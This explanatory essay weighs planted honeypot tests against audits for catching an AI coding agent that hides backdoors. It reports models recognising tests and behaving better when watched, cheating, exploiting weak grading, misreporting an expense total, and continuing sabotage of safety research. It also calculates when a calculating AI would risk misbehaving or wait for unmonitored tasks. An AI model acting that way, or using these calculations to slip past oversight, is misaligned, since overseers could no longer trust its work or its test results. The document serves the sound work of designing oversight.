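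The replay covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. From the planted test alone, Astra's rate of misbehaviour would have looked like zero, though OpenAI notes that the test covered only two planted targets in unusually hard exercises. But it would have been hard to predict from the low rates in the replay that GPT-5.6 Sol would attack the forbidden target more than half the time when its real task was almost impossible.

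## What happens if the AI can tell a planted test from real work?

GPT-6 Astra's clean record on OpenAI's planted targets is less reassuring if the model noticed that it was in a test.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three things. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked to. It may say unprompted, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it might be in a test. It may also act differently because it thinks it is in a test. Only this change in behaviour makes a planted test misleading, and it can happen without the model mentioning a test.

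### Can models recognise tests when asked?

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They showed transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In some of those conversations, users were informally testing the model, so the label wasn't really wrong.

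Some of the traditional evaluations were maths exams and coding benchmarks, which nobody had tried to disguise. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues also counted how often the model reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment and how often it reasoned about how people would check its work. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

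Replayed coding work is harder to make convincing because another model has to imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked wrong 11.6% of the time. When the simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge picked wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But these simulations continued ordinary work, whereas a planted test also has to contain a temptation.

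The UK AI Security Institute's case study from April 2026 suggests that models can recognize a test much more easily when it contains a temptation to misbehave. Souly and colleagues compared real use of Claude Code at the institute with simulated sessions, some with ordinary tasks and some with opportunities for sabotage. When they showed models a real transcript and a simulated ordinary one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models identified the sabotage simulations as tests more often than the ordinary ones.

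A convincing simulation therefore solves only part of the problem, because the task itself can make the AI suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if real work contains the same mix of tasks as the tests, since the AI would then be about equally suspicious of both. In the running example, this is a reason to model planted tests on login tasks the AI already gets.

The April result may already be out of date. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 includes newer results from the institute. Opus 5 could tell real transcripts from simulated copies in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute had switched to prompts that draw out this ability better, so these figures can't be compared with April's. But Opus 5 did best of the five models in the July comparison.

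Tests built from real sessions may be harder for an AI to recognize. Anthropic checked this for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, using a probe for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with testing and monitoring, and the model's own rating, at the end of each transcript, of how likely it was to be a test. On both measures, wholly simulated scenarios were the easiest to tell from real use. The probe couldn't distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. The model's ratings could, but they didn't distinguish invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment from real use.

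The two measures disagree because of differences between the real transcripts Anthropic used for comparison, so neither result is conclusive. Anthropic still thinks that starting from real sessions makes tests more realistic, but notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real session to copy.

Both American and Chinese models have shown the ability to detect tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

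### Do models mention it unprompted?

In the April case study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. Claude Opus 4.1's rates were generally lower than either model's. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning. They counted any mention, even a hypothetical one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

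These rates greatly understate how often a model could recognise a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but a separate copy of the model recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the institute's main sabotage tests. The institute credits this low rate mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic, but Opus 5 could still identify the tests when asked.

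Models may also take a test into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and ran it on Opus 5 transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning. In one, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool's description included the words "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note.

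Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic selected them because something seemed wrong, so they don't show how common this is. The tool's descriptions may also be inaccurate.

Anthropic has since published rates. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge model scores each transcript of Anthropic's behavioural tests from 1 to 10 on this kind of internal evidence. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test influenced a specific choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of the four.

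Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its measurements imperfect and accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. For anyone who relies on planted tests, that matters more than the 43%.

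Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which models behaved worse in a test than in real work, the opposite of what people usually worry about. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

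The models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then seemed like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but a failed test can evidently mislead people too.

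A small experiment found the more worrying pattern in one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If noticing a test had the same effect as reading that line, it would prevent about 79% of Fable 5.2's cheating and about 7% of Fable 5.1's.

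peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. But other observations point the same way. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the planted tests in peralice's benchmark, yet it seemed to overclaim and to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with testing and monitoring while the model worked. The model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without the intervention.

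Some of Mythos Preview's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on the model knowing it was being tested, although weakening those patterns may also have made it less cautious in general. In its June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the behavioural effects as modest so far.

Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In another of the institute's tests, the model takes over partway through a session in which it has apparently been compromising safety research. Claude Mythos 5 actively continued compromising the research in 13.6% of runs, although it could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use when asked. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 runs.

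This makes it hard to interpret the lack of confirmed sabotage in the April study. The four models may not have been inclined to sabotage research, but they may also have held back because they suspected a test or, as Souly and colleagues caution, weren't confident enough of getting away with it. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also often refused the work, and those refusals don't show how they would have done it.

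Running more tests helps less if the AI tends to recognise all of them or none, which may happen when they are built in the same way. Suppose it misbehaves in one in ten of the tests that it doesn't recognise. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each of 50 tests, it passes them all about 8% of the time. If the tests instead share a flaw that gives it a 50% chance of recognising all of them and otherwise none, it passes them all about 50% of the time.

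### How sure can the AI be?

In many of these experiments, someone asks the model whether a transcript is a test. In deployment, the AI has to judge this without being asked, and its confidence should depend on how common tests are.

Suppose the AI becomes suspicious of tests 18 times as often as of real work, which is roughly the ratio of 98.9% to 5.38%. By Bayes' rule, suspicion then multiplies the odds that the task is a test by 18. If one task in ten is a test, the odds rise from 1:9 to 18:9, a probability of 67%. If one task in a thousand is a test, they rise from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of under 2%.

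| Share of tasks that are tests | Probability of a test if the task seems suspicious | Probability of a test if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.001% |

The last column uses the same two percentages, which mean that 1.1% of tests and 94.6% of real tasks raise no suspicion.

These calculations assume that the AI knows how common tests are, updates correctly, and finds planted tests as suspicious as GPT-5.2's copy found traditional evaluations. Careful testers could probably make their tests less suspicious. The copy also saw complete transcripts, while an AI at work has to decide partway through.

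The institute's 95% figure is Opus 5's accuracy at picking out the test in pairs that contained exactly one, so the model wouldn't necessarily be 95% sure about a single task. Suppose its suspicion follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real tasks. It could then flag about 75% of tests while wrongly flagging 5% of real tasks, which would make it about 15 times as likely to flag a test as a real task. Opus 4.7, whose accuracy on pairs was 72%, would be only about 4 times as likely at the same 5% error rate.

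Keeping tests rare helps against an AI that misbehaves unless it is fairly sure it is being tested, but not against one that misbehaves only when it is fairly sure it isn't. The second kind of AI would wait for tasks that don't make it suspect a test, and these include nearly all of the real work but hardly any of the tests.

### How likely must a test be to deter the AI?

How sure the AI needs to be depends on what it could gain or lose. Let *G* be its gain from misbehaving on a real task and *L* its loss from getting caught in a test. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the current task being a test. On average, misbehaving is worth

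(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

The AI does better to behave well when this is negative, which happens when

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If getting caught costs it nine times as much as a successful backdoor gains, it refrains once the probability of a test exceeds 10%.

The condition applies only to an AI that weighs gains against losses. It also assumes that behaving well is worth nothing to the AI, that testers notice every failure, and that nobody catches misbehaviour on real tasks. If audits do catch some misbehaviour on real tasks, *q* becomes the total probability of getting caught, provided the AI's loss is the same either way.

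Deterrence depends on the share of tempting tasks that are tests. The running example has 50 planted login tests and 1,000 real login tasks, so tests make up 4.8% of the total, which is enough to deter an AI for which *L* is more than 20 times *G*. With only 100 real login tasks, the same 50 tests would make up a third of the total, enough to deter an AI for which *L* is more than twice *G*.

Testers who want to detect misbehaviour should keep tests rare enough that the AI will risk misbehaving on a task that might be a test. If they want to deter misbehaviour instead, tests should be common enough that the AI won't take that risk.

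The next table shows this for an AI that has *L* equal to nine times *G*, knows how many tests there are, and hides a backdoor whenever doing so is worth it on average. In the columns for recognisable tests, 98.9% of tests and 5.38% of real tasks make the AI suspicious. To keep the rows comparable, nobody stops the AI after it fails a test.

| Tests among 1,000 real login tasks | Tests failed, unrecognisable | Real backdoors, unrecognisable | Tests failed, recognisable | Real backdoors, recognisable |
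|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 946 |
| 112 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 946 |

If the AI can't recognise tests, 50 of them expose it completely and 112 deter it completely. With 112, the testers learn nothing about what it would do without the tests. A real AI would have only a rough idea of the number of tests, so the shift from exposure to deterrence would be more gradual. At four audits each, 112 tests would also use more than twice the organisation's audit budget.

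If the AI can recognise tests, six tests expose it more reliably than 50. With only six, even a task that looks like a test is probably real, so the AI misbehaves anyway. With 50, it behaves well whenever it is suspicious, and has about a 42% chance of failing at least one test. The 50 tests also deter it poorly, because it holds back only on the 54 real tasks that happen to look like tests. Deterring it on the other 946 would take about 9,600 tests.

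### Attackers who know about decoys

Deterrence depends on how many tests the AI believes there are, and an organisation can influence that belief by announcing that it runs tests. The Tularosa experiments in computer security studied how a similar announcement affects human attackers.

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed data from an experiment in which more than 130 professional penetration testers, who break into networks to find their weaknesses, attacked a network set up for the study. The experimenters varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they mentioned deception to the attackers. Attackers who faced decoys and knew about them were the most affected, compared with those who faced no deception.

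This is good news for a network's defender, because decoys can remain useful after attackers learn they exist. Someone who wants to know whether an AI would misbehave has more reason to keep the tests secret. The comparison is also limited, because the penetration testers were told to attack and could choose among several machines, while an AI may not be inclined to do harm and usually gets one task at a time.

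An announcement would also do little to deter an AI that is good at recognising tests. By the belief calculation above, even if the AI thought that half of all tempting tasks were tests, it would see only about a 1% chance that a task that raised no suspicion was a test.

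## Which strategy catches which kind of misbehaviour, and how should a budget be divided?

Honeypotting can't catch an AI that recognises every planted test, but ordinary audits may catch it easily. Other AIs get past the audits but fail the tests. The table shows the chance of catching each of four kinds of AI at least once if the running example's whole budget is spent on either 200 audits or 50 planted tests, where each test uses as much of the budget as four audits. These figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that auditors find every flaw in the work they read and testers notice every failure.

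| How the AI behaves | First 200 tasks audited | 200 audits spread evenly | 50 tests before release | 50 tests spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: takes 10% of its chances, which arise in 10% of tasks | 87% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Rare opportunities: takes 20% of its chances, which arise in 1% of tasks | 33% | 33% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Late start: like the constant rate, but only from task 5,001 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 93% |
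| Good behaviour in tests: recognises every test, and misbehaves on 1% of real tasks | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The AIs in the first three rows do not recognise tests. Only spread audits have some chance against all four patterns, though they do poorly when opportunities are rare. They are also the only option that works against an AI that both starts late and recognises tests.

The 87% for early audits in the bottom row depends on the AI treating early work like any other work. If it guesses that people read the first tasks closely, it may behave well on those too, and should then be counted as a late starter.

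### When do planted tests beat early audits?

An early audit catches the AI only if the task offers a chance to misbehave (*o*), the AI takes it (*a*) and the auditor finds the flaw (*s*), so each audit catches the AI with probability *oas*. A planted test always offers a chance to misbehave, so it catches the AI with probability *a*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the rate at which the AI recognises tests. But a test costs more than an audit, by a factor of *c*, so testing yields *a*(1 − *d*)/*c* expected catches for the price of one audit.

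Take-up appears in both expressions and cancels. Planted tests therefore find more than early audits when

(1 − *d*)/*c* > *o* × *s*

If 1% of tasks offer a chance to misbehave, auditors are perfect and a test costs as much as four audits, the right-hand side is 0.01 and the condition becomes 1 − *d* > 0.04. Tests are then the better use of the budget until the AI recognises about 96% of them. The organisation can make this comparison without knowing how often the AI takes its chances to misbehave, which is what it is trying to find out.

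Software engineers reached the same result for ordinary bugs. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares tests aimed at likely faults with tests drawn at random from normal use. For a program with one rare fault, aimed tests do better if the number of tests times each test's chance of hitting the fault is higher than it is for random tests. On a fixed budget, aiming therefore has to raise each test's chance of hitting the fault by a larger factor than it reduces the number of tests.

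The next table varies one quantity at a time from the 1% example and ends with the values from the original running example.

| Opportunity share (*o*) | Auditor sensitivity (*s*) | Test cost (*c*) | Recognition rate at which tests stop winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 0% |
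| 10% | 0.8 | 4 | 68% |

If each honeypot uses as much of the budget as 100 audits, upfront auditing does at least as well as honeypotting, even against an AI that never recognises a honeypot. The same is true when each honeypot uses as much as four audits, if a quarter of all real tasks give the AI a chance to misbehave, because real work then provides plenty of these chances without using any of the budget.

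Recognition rates from experiments don't translate directly into *d*, because recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. The copy of GPT-5.2 that labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations correctly would be past the 96% break-even if it also behaved well every time it recognised a test. In peralice's small experiment, a line announcing a test reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about 79%. If every planted test had the same effect, *d* would be about 0.79, and planted tests would still be clearly better than upfront auditing in the 1% example.

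The formula also implies that making tests more realistic is most valuable when the AI recognises nearly all of them. Suppose a test uses as much of the budget as four audits, and the AI recognises it 90% of the time. If doubling the budget per test reduced recognition to 75%, the yield (1 − *d*)/*c* would rise from 0.025 to about 0.031, so the more realistic test would be better even though the total budget covers only half as many. If the same doubling reduced recognition from 50% to 25%, the yield would fall from 0.125 to about 0.094, and it would be better to run more of the simpler tests.

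### What the break-even leaves out

The formula assumes that an AI that doesn't recognise a test takes staged chances as often as real ones. If it took staged chances only a tenth as often because they were less tempting, the break-even in the 1% example would fall from 96% to 60%.

It also counts only catches, which leaves out the backdoors auditors stop in the work they read. Including them makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose the AI that misbehaves in 20% of its chances, which arise in 1% of tasks, recognises 96% of planted tests. Either strategy then catches it about a third of the time. If the organisation withdraws the AI after a catch, an average of 13.1 backdoors get through with early audits and 13.4 with tests before release. The averages are close because reading 2% of the work directly prevents little harm, and almost all the protection comes from withdrawing the AI.

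Audits can turn up faults that nobody thought to test for, a benefit the formula leaves out. The size of that benefit depends on how often such faults emerge and how common each one is. Across the GPT-5 releases they studied, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic, the calculator hacking. It was rare enough in GPT-5.4's traffic that 200 human audits would probably have missed it.

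More seriously, this comparison ignores that auditors can choose which tasks to audit. If people can tell which tasks offer a chance to misbehave, they can audit only those, and *o* among the audited tasks becomes 1. If one planted test uses as much of the budget as four audits, auditing then catches more than planted tests for the same budget, even if the AI recognises none of the tests, unless auditors find fewer than a quarter of flaws. With 100 login tasks in the deployment, arriving about one a day, auditors could read every one with half the budget. If they found every flaw, an AI that takes 20% of its chances to misbehave would very likely be caught within the first few weeks.

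So planted tests have an advantage because the real opportunities for misbehaviour are hard to find. If people have a reliable list of sensitive tasks, they should probably audit those tasks before building any tests. But the list covers only the opportunities that people noticed, and a capable AI may notice others. People also have to wait for sensitive tasks to arrive, while they can run planted tests before release.

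Finding more misbehaviour doesn't always reduce harm. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which aimed tests keep finding faults that almost never matter in real use while the serious ones remain. This is a problem mainly when the organisation trains away each behaviour it finds and carries on, rather than withdrawing the AI after one failed test. For example, fifty tests might reveal ten strange behaviours that each occur once in 100,000 real tasks, and fixing all ten would make the AI barely safer.

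They also construct a program with one large fault and 19 small ones, for which the ranking of the two strategies changes with the number of tests. After 400 tests, random testing is more likely to have found at least one fault (69% against 64%), but aimed testing leaves a more reliable program because it is better at finding the large fault. From about 1,300 tests, random testing is better on reliability too. The case is contrived and the gaps are small, but it is a fair reason to reconsider the choice of strategy as testing continues.

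For the same reason, the share of planted tests that an AI fails is not its failure rate in real work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the distinction between fault-seeking and representative tests to language models, and points out that the results of fault-seeking tests need correcting for how often each kind of case arises in use. Suppose an AI fails 5 of 25 staged login tasks and none of 25 staged chances to delete data, and that in real work login tasks make up 1% of tasks and chances to delete data make up 5%. All the failures were in login tasks, so the estimated failure rate is 20% of 1%, or 0.2% of real tasks. Multiplying the overall test failure rate of 10% by the combined 6% would wrongly give 0.6%.

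### An AI that starts late

Suppose the AI behaves perfectly for the first 5,000 tasks and then hides a backdoor in 1% of its programs. Auditing the first 200 tasks catches nothing. If people instead audit every 50th task, 100 of the audits come after the change, and the chance that at least one finds a backdoor is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

All 50 expected backdoors go into use if the audits are done early, but the average falls to about 31 if the audits are spread out and the AI is withdrawn when a backdoor is first caught.

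The chance of catching misbehaviour depends on when it starts. If it starts at task 2,001, 160 audits remain and the chance is 80%. If it starts at task 9,001, only 20 remain and the chance is 18%, but the later start produces only about 10 backdoors, compared with 80 for the earlier one.

Early planted tests can fail in the same way. If the AI's inclinations change halfway through, for example because the developer replaces the model, 50 clean tests from before release provide no evidence about its behaviour in the second half. Spreading the tests evenly leaves 25 for after the change. If the AI then misbehaves at 10% of its opportunities and doesn't recognise the tests, it has about a 93% chance of failing at least one.

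An AI may also start misbehaving late because it was willing from the beginning but had no opportunity until login work arrived in the third month. Early audits miss this as well, because the early work contains no misbehaviour. Early planted tests can catch it, because testers can stage login work before the real work exists. An AI that misbehaves at 10% of its opportunities has a more than 99% chance of failing at least one of 50 tests.

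How to divide the budget therefore depends on what people expect to change during the deployment. If they expect new kinds of work, testing the AI on that work early is the best protection. If they expect a new model, or an AI that waits for scrutiny to fade, they need to save some of the checking for later. The rates that Williams and colleagues measured also changed from week to week within a deployment, so spending the whole budget at the start would be risky even if the model stayed the same.

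### Dividing the budget between two possible AIs

An organisation rarely knows which pattern it faces. Suppose that, if its AI misbehaves at all, it is one of two kinds. The "test-blind" AI recognises no tests and takes 20% of its opportunities, which arise in 1% of tasks. The "test-aware" AI recognises every test and misbehaves on 1% of real tasks. With *K* early audits and *T* planted tests, the chances of catching them are

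test-blind: 1 − 0.998^*K* × 0.8^*T*

test-aware: 1 − 0.99^*K*

At four audits per test, a budget of 200 means that *K* + 4*T* = 200. These are some of the possible splits:

| Early audits | Planted tests | Chance of catching the test-blind AI | Chance of catching the test-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 33% | 87% |
| 184 | 4 | 72% | 84% |
| 172 | 7 | 85% | 82% |
| 148 | 13 | 96% | 77% |
| 116 | 21 | 99% | 69% |
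| 0 | 50 | almost 100% | 0% |

Replacing 28 audits with seven tests raises the chance of catching the test-blind AI from 33% to 85%, and lowers the chance of catching the test-aware one by only about four percentage points. The first few tests help a lot because each has a 20% chance of a catch, while the last 28 audits add little to the chance of a catch after the first 172.

The best split depends on how likely people think each of the two AIs is. If they think both are equally likely, 13 tests and 148 audits give the highest overall chance of a catch, about 87%. If they give the test-blind AI a 20% chance, the best number of tests is seven. At 10% it is four, and at 90% it is 21. The best plan has no tests only if they give the test-blind AI less than about a 4% chance.

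The cost of a test changes the split in a less obvious way. With equal odds on the two AIs, the best plans are:

| Cost of a test, in audits | Planted tests | Early audits | Share of budget spent on tests | Test-blind AI caught | Test-aware AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 10% | 99% | 84% |
| 4 | 13 | 148 | 26% | 96% | 77% |
| 10 | 8 | 120 | 40% | 87% | 70% |
| 20 | 4 | 120 | 40% | 68% | 70% |
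| 40 | 1 | 160 | 20% | 42% | 80% |

As each test takes up more of the audit budget, the organisation should use fewer tests but at first give them a larger share of the budget in total, because even a handful is worth having. It should stop using tests only when each one takes up at least as much of the budget as about 48 audits.

### Which check to do next

Search theory offers a simple way to reach the same split one step at a time. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes, some of which take longer to search than others. A search can also miss the object when it is there. To find it as quickly as possible on average, she should always open the box with the highest value of

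probability that the object is in the box × chance that a search finds it / time the search takes

After each failed search, she lowers the probability for that box and compares again.

The same arithmetic works here, though the comparison isn't exact because an audit looks for both AIs at once. If the two AIs are equally likely, a first test has a 0.5 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.025 chance of catching the AI per audit's worth of effort, while a first audit has a 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.006 chance. So the organisation should begin with a test. Each clean test makes the test-blind AI less likely, and after eight of them an audit becomes the better choice. From then on, the organisation should run one more test after about every 28 clean audits, because clean audits gradually make the test-blind AI more likely again. With a budget of 200, this gives 13 tests in total, which is the best split from the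 table.

This order is also practical because the organisation can run the first eight tests before release, when there is no real work to audit yet. The chance that the AI never misbehaves doesn't affect the order, since it reduces the value of tests and audits by the same factor.

An organisation that can't put odds on which of the two AIs it faces can choose the split that gives the best chance against whichever is harder to catch. That split is seven tests and 172 audits, which gives at least an 82% chance of catching whichever AI it faces. The chances for the two AIs are nearly equal, much as in Lidbetter's result that, if an opponent chooses which box holds the object, the searcher's best strategy takes the same time on average wherever the object is. If the two AIs are in fact equally likely, the overall chance of a catch is about three percentage points lower than with the best split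 for those odds, which seems acceptable for not having to guess.

A plan tuned to one guess about the AI can do much worse if that guess is wrong. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) makes this point about software whose future use is uncertain: the best testing plan for one pattern of use may perform badly under another. Spending the whole budget on 50 tests is an extreme case, since it is almost perfect against the test-blind AI but worthless against the test-aware one.

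### Why a mixture usually wins

The advantage of mixing doesn't depend on these two invented AIs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that repeating one method has diminishing returns whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. A fault that the first attempt misses is probably hard for that method to find, so a second attempt will probably miss it too.

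Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the programs by running them. On average, a reader missed 43% of the faults. If every fault were equally hard to find, two independent readers would both miss 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%. Using the actual miss rates for each fault, they calculate that two readers would miss 24% and two testers 31%, but one of each would miss only 19%. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers.

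Mixing methods can also be worse than using only one. Testers were better than readers at finding one type of fault, which made up a quarter of the faults in the experiment. If it had made up half, two testers would have done very slightly better than one tester and one reader. Mixing helps only if the benefit of variety outweighs the loss from using a weaker method, and planted tests are a very weak method if nearly all the suspicion falls on test-aware AIs.

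When testing takes a lot of setup, running only a few tests can be a waste. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a paper on inspection games, reports that an inspector should spread effort across targets when each extra unit of effort adds less than the last, but concentrate it when each adds more. Suppose that testers must first build a simulated workplace, which uses as much of the budget as 60 audits, and that each test then uses as much as four. If the two AIs are equally likely, the overall chance of a catch is about 60% with no tests, 57% with one and 77% with twelve. Under these assumptions, the organisation should build the simulation only if it will run enough tests to make up for the audits it gives up.

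None of these splits protects against an AI that starts misbehaving after the audits end, if all the audits come first. Spreading the 172 audits evenly gives a 58% chance of catching an AI that misbehaves on 1% of tasks from task 5,001 onward. Even spacing doesn't change the chance of eventually catching the test-blind or test-aware AI, but more of their backdoors enter use before they are caught. Auditing the first 100 tasks and spreading the other 72 audits over the rest lowers the chance of catching the AI that starts at task 5,001 to about 30%.

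### How audits and tests improve each other

The early audits give testers a record of what real work looks like, which they badly need because models often recognise tests from their format. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled transcripts as tests largely because of obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Testers who have just read 200 real tasks are less likely to include such clues.

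Real sessions also contain accidents that people may not think to invent. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, and that replaying a session with its original failures can preserve this effect. An ordinary record of a server timing out may therefore make a better planted test than an elaborate story about corporate crime. Auditors who read real tasks can also count how many offered a chance to misbehave, which the organisation can use to estimate *o* for the break-even.

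Planted flaws let the organisation estimate *s*, which it needs to calculate the bound on the misbehaviour rate, and they use up few audits. Suppose the organisation uses 20 of its 200 audits on planted flaws and the auditors find 15, which puts *s* at about 75%. If the other 180 audits are clean and are a random sample of the work, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(180 × 0.75), or 2.2%. That is only slightly above the 2% it would get from 200 clean audits if it already knew that *s* was 75%.

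The value of *s* has surprisingly little effect on how to split the budget. If auditors find only half the flaws they read, the best plan for equal odds is still 13 tests and 148 audits. Each audit is less effective against the test-aware AI, but that AI is also more likely to have escaped detection so far, and the two effects nearly cancel. But the chance of catching it falls from 77% to 52%, so the organisation should be much less confident after a clean result.

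Using both strategies can also reveal whether the tests work. Suppose the AI passes 50 staged login tasks, and auditors then find backdoors in 2 of the first 20 real ones. That suggests the AI inserts backdoors in about 10% of real login tasks. If it did the same in staged tasks, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50. Either the AI recognised the tests or they differed from real work in some other way that affected its behaviour. Two finds are too few to be sure, since the true rate could be as low as about 1%, and the AI could then easily pass 50 tests. But they are still much stronger evidence against the tests than the test results alone could provide.

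### When an honest AI looks guilty

So far, the calculations have treated every suspicious flaw as proof of misbehaviour. Honest AIs also write insecure code, and some of their mistakes look deliberate. If honest work contains a backdoor-like flaw once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that 200 audits include at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

An organisation that withdraws its AI at the first such flaw would therefore withdraw a perfectly honest one almost one time in five.

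There is no published rate for honest mistakes that look like backdoors, but ordinary security flaws are far more common than one in 1,000. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public code repositories, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. If one in a hundred of those flawed files had a weakness that looked deliberate, the rate would be about one file in 800.

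Other measurements give very different numbers because they count different things. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, 38% of AI-written samples failed the latest tests by Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. The tests target four known types of weakness, so they are closer to planted tests than to a sample of real work. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the changes AI agents submitted to software projects caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, but this could include changes that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another.

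Suppose people initially see a 10% chance that the AI hides backdoors in 1% of its programs. Suppose also that honest mistakes add backdoor-like flaws to another 0.1%, and that auditors can't tell the two apart. If auditors check 200 programs and find at least one suspicious flaw, the chance that the AI is hiding backdoors rises to about 35%. That justifies a serious investigation, but the AI is still probably honest. If they find at least two, the chance rises to about 80%, provided that honest mistakes are independent. They may not be, since an AI that misunderstands a security library will probably make the same mistake every time it uses it.

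Auditors who suspect sabotage too readily make this much worse. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged and the auditors in their study had the same error rates in real use, only about 1.6% of the auditors' alarms would be genuine.

Planted tests can also produce false alarms. If one piece of work in 1,000 contains an honest slip that looks like a backdoor, 50 tests have only about a 5% chance of a false alarm, lower than for 200 audits because they involve fewer pieces of work. But testers choose tasks where a flaw would matter, and honest slips may happen in those same tasks. If all the slips occur in login code, which makes up a tenth of the work, the rate in login tasks is 1%, and 50 staged login tasks have about a 39% chance of producing at least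 one slip.

Testers can check a suspicious result by rerunning the test with the motive removed. If auditors find a flaw in real work, testers can turn the original task into a planted test and check it the same way. Until those results are in, people can keep the AI away from login code, since this precaution does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.
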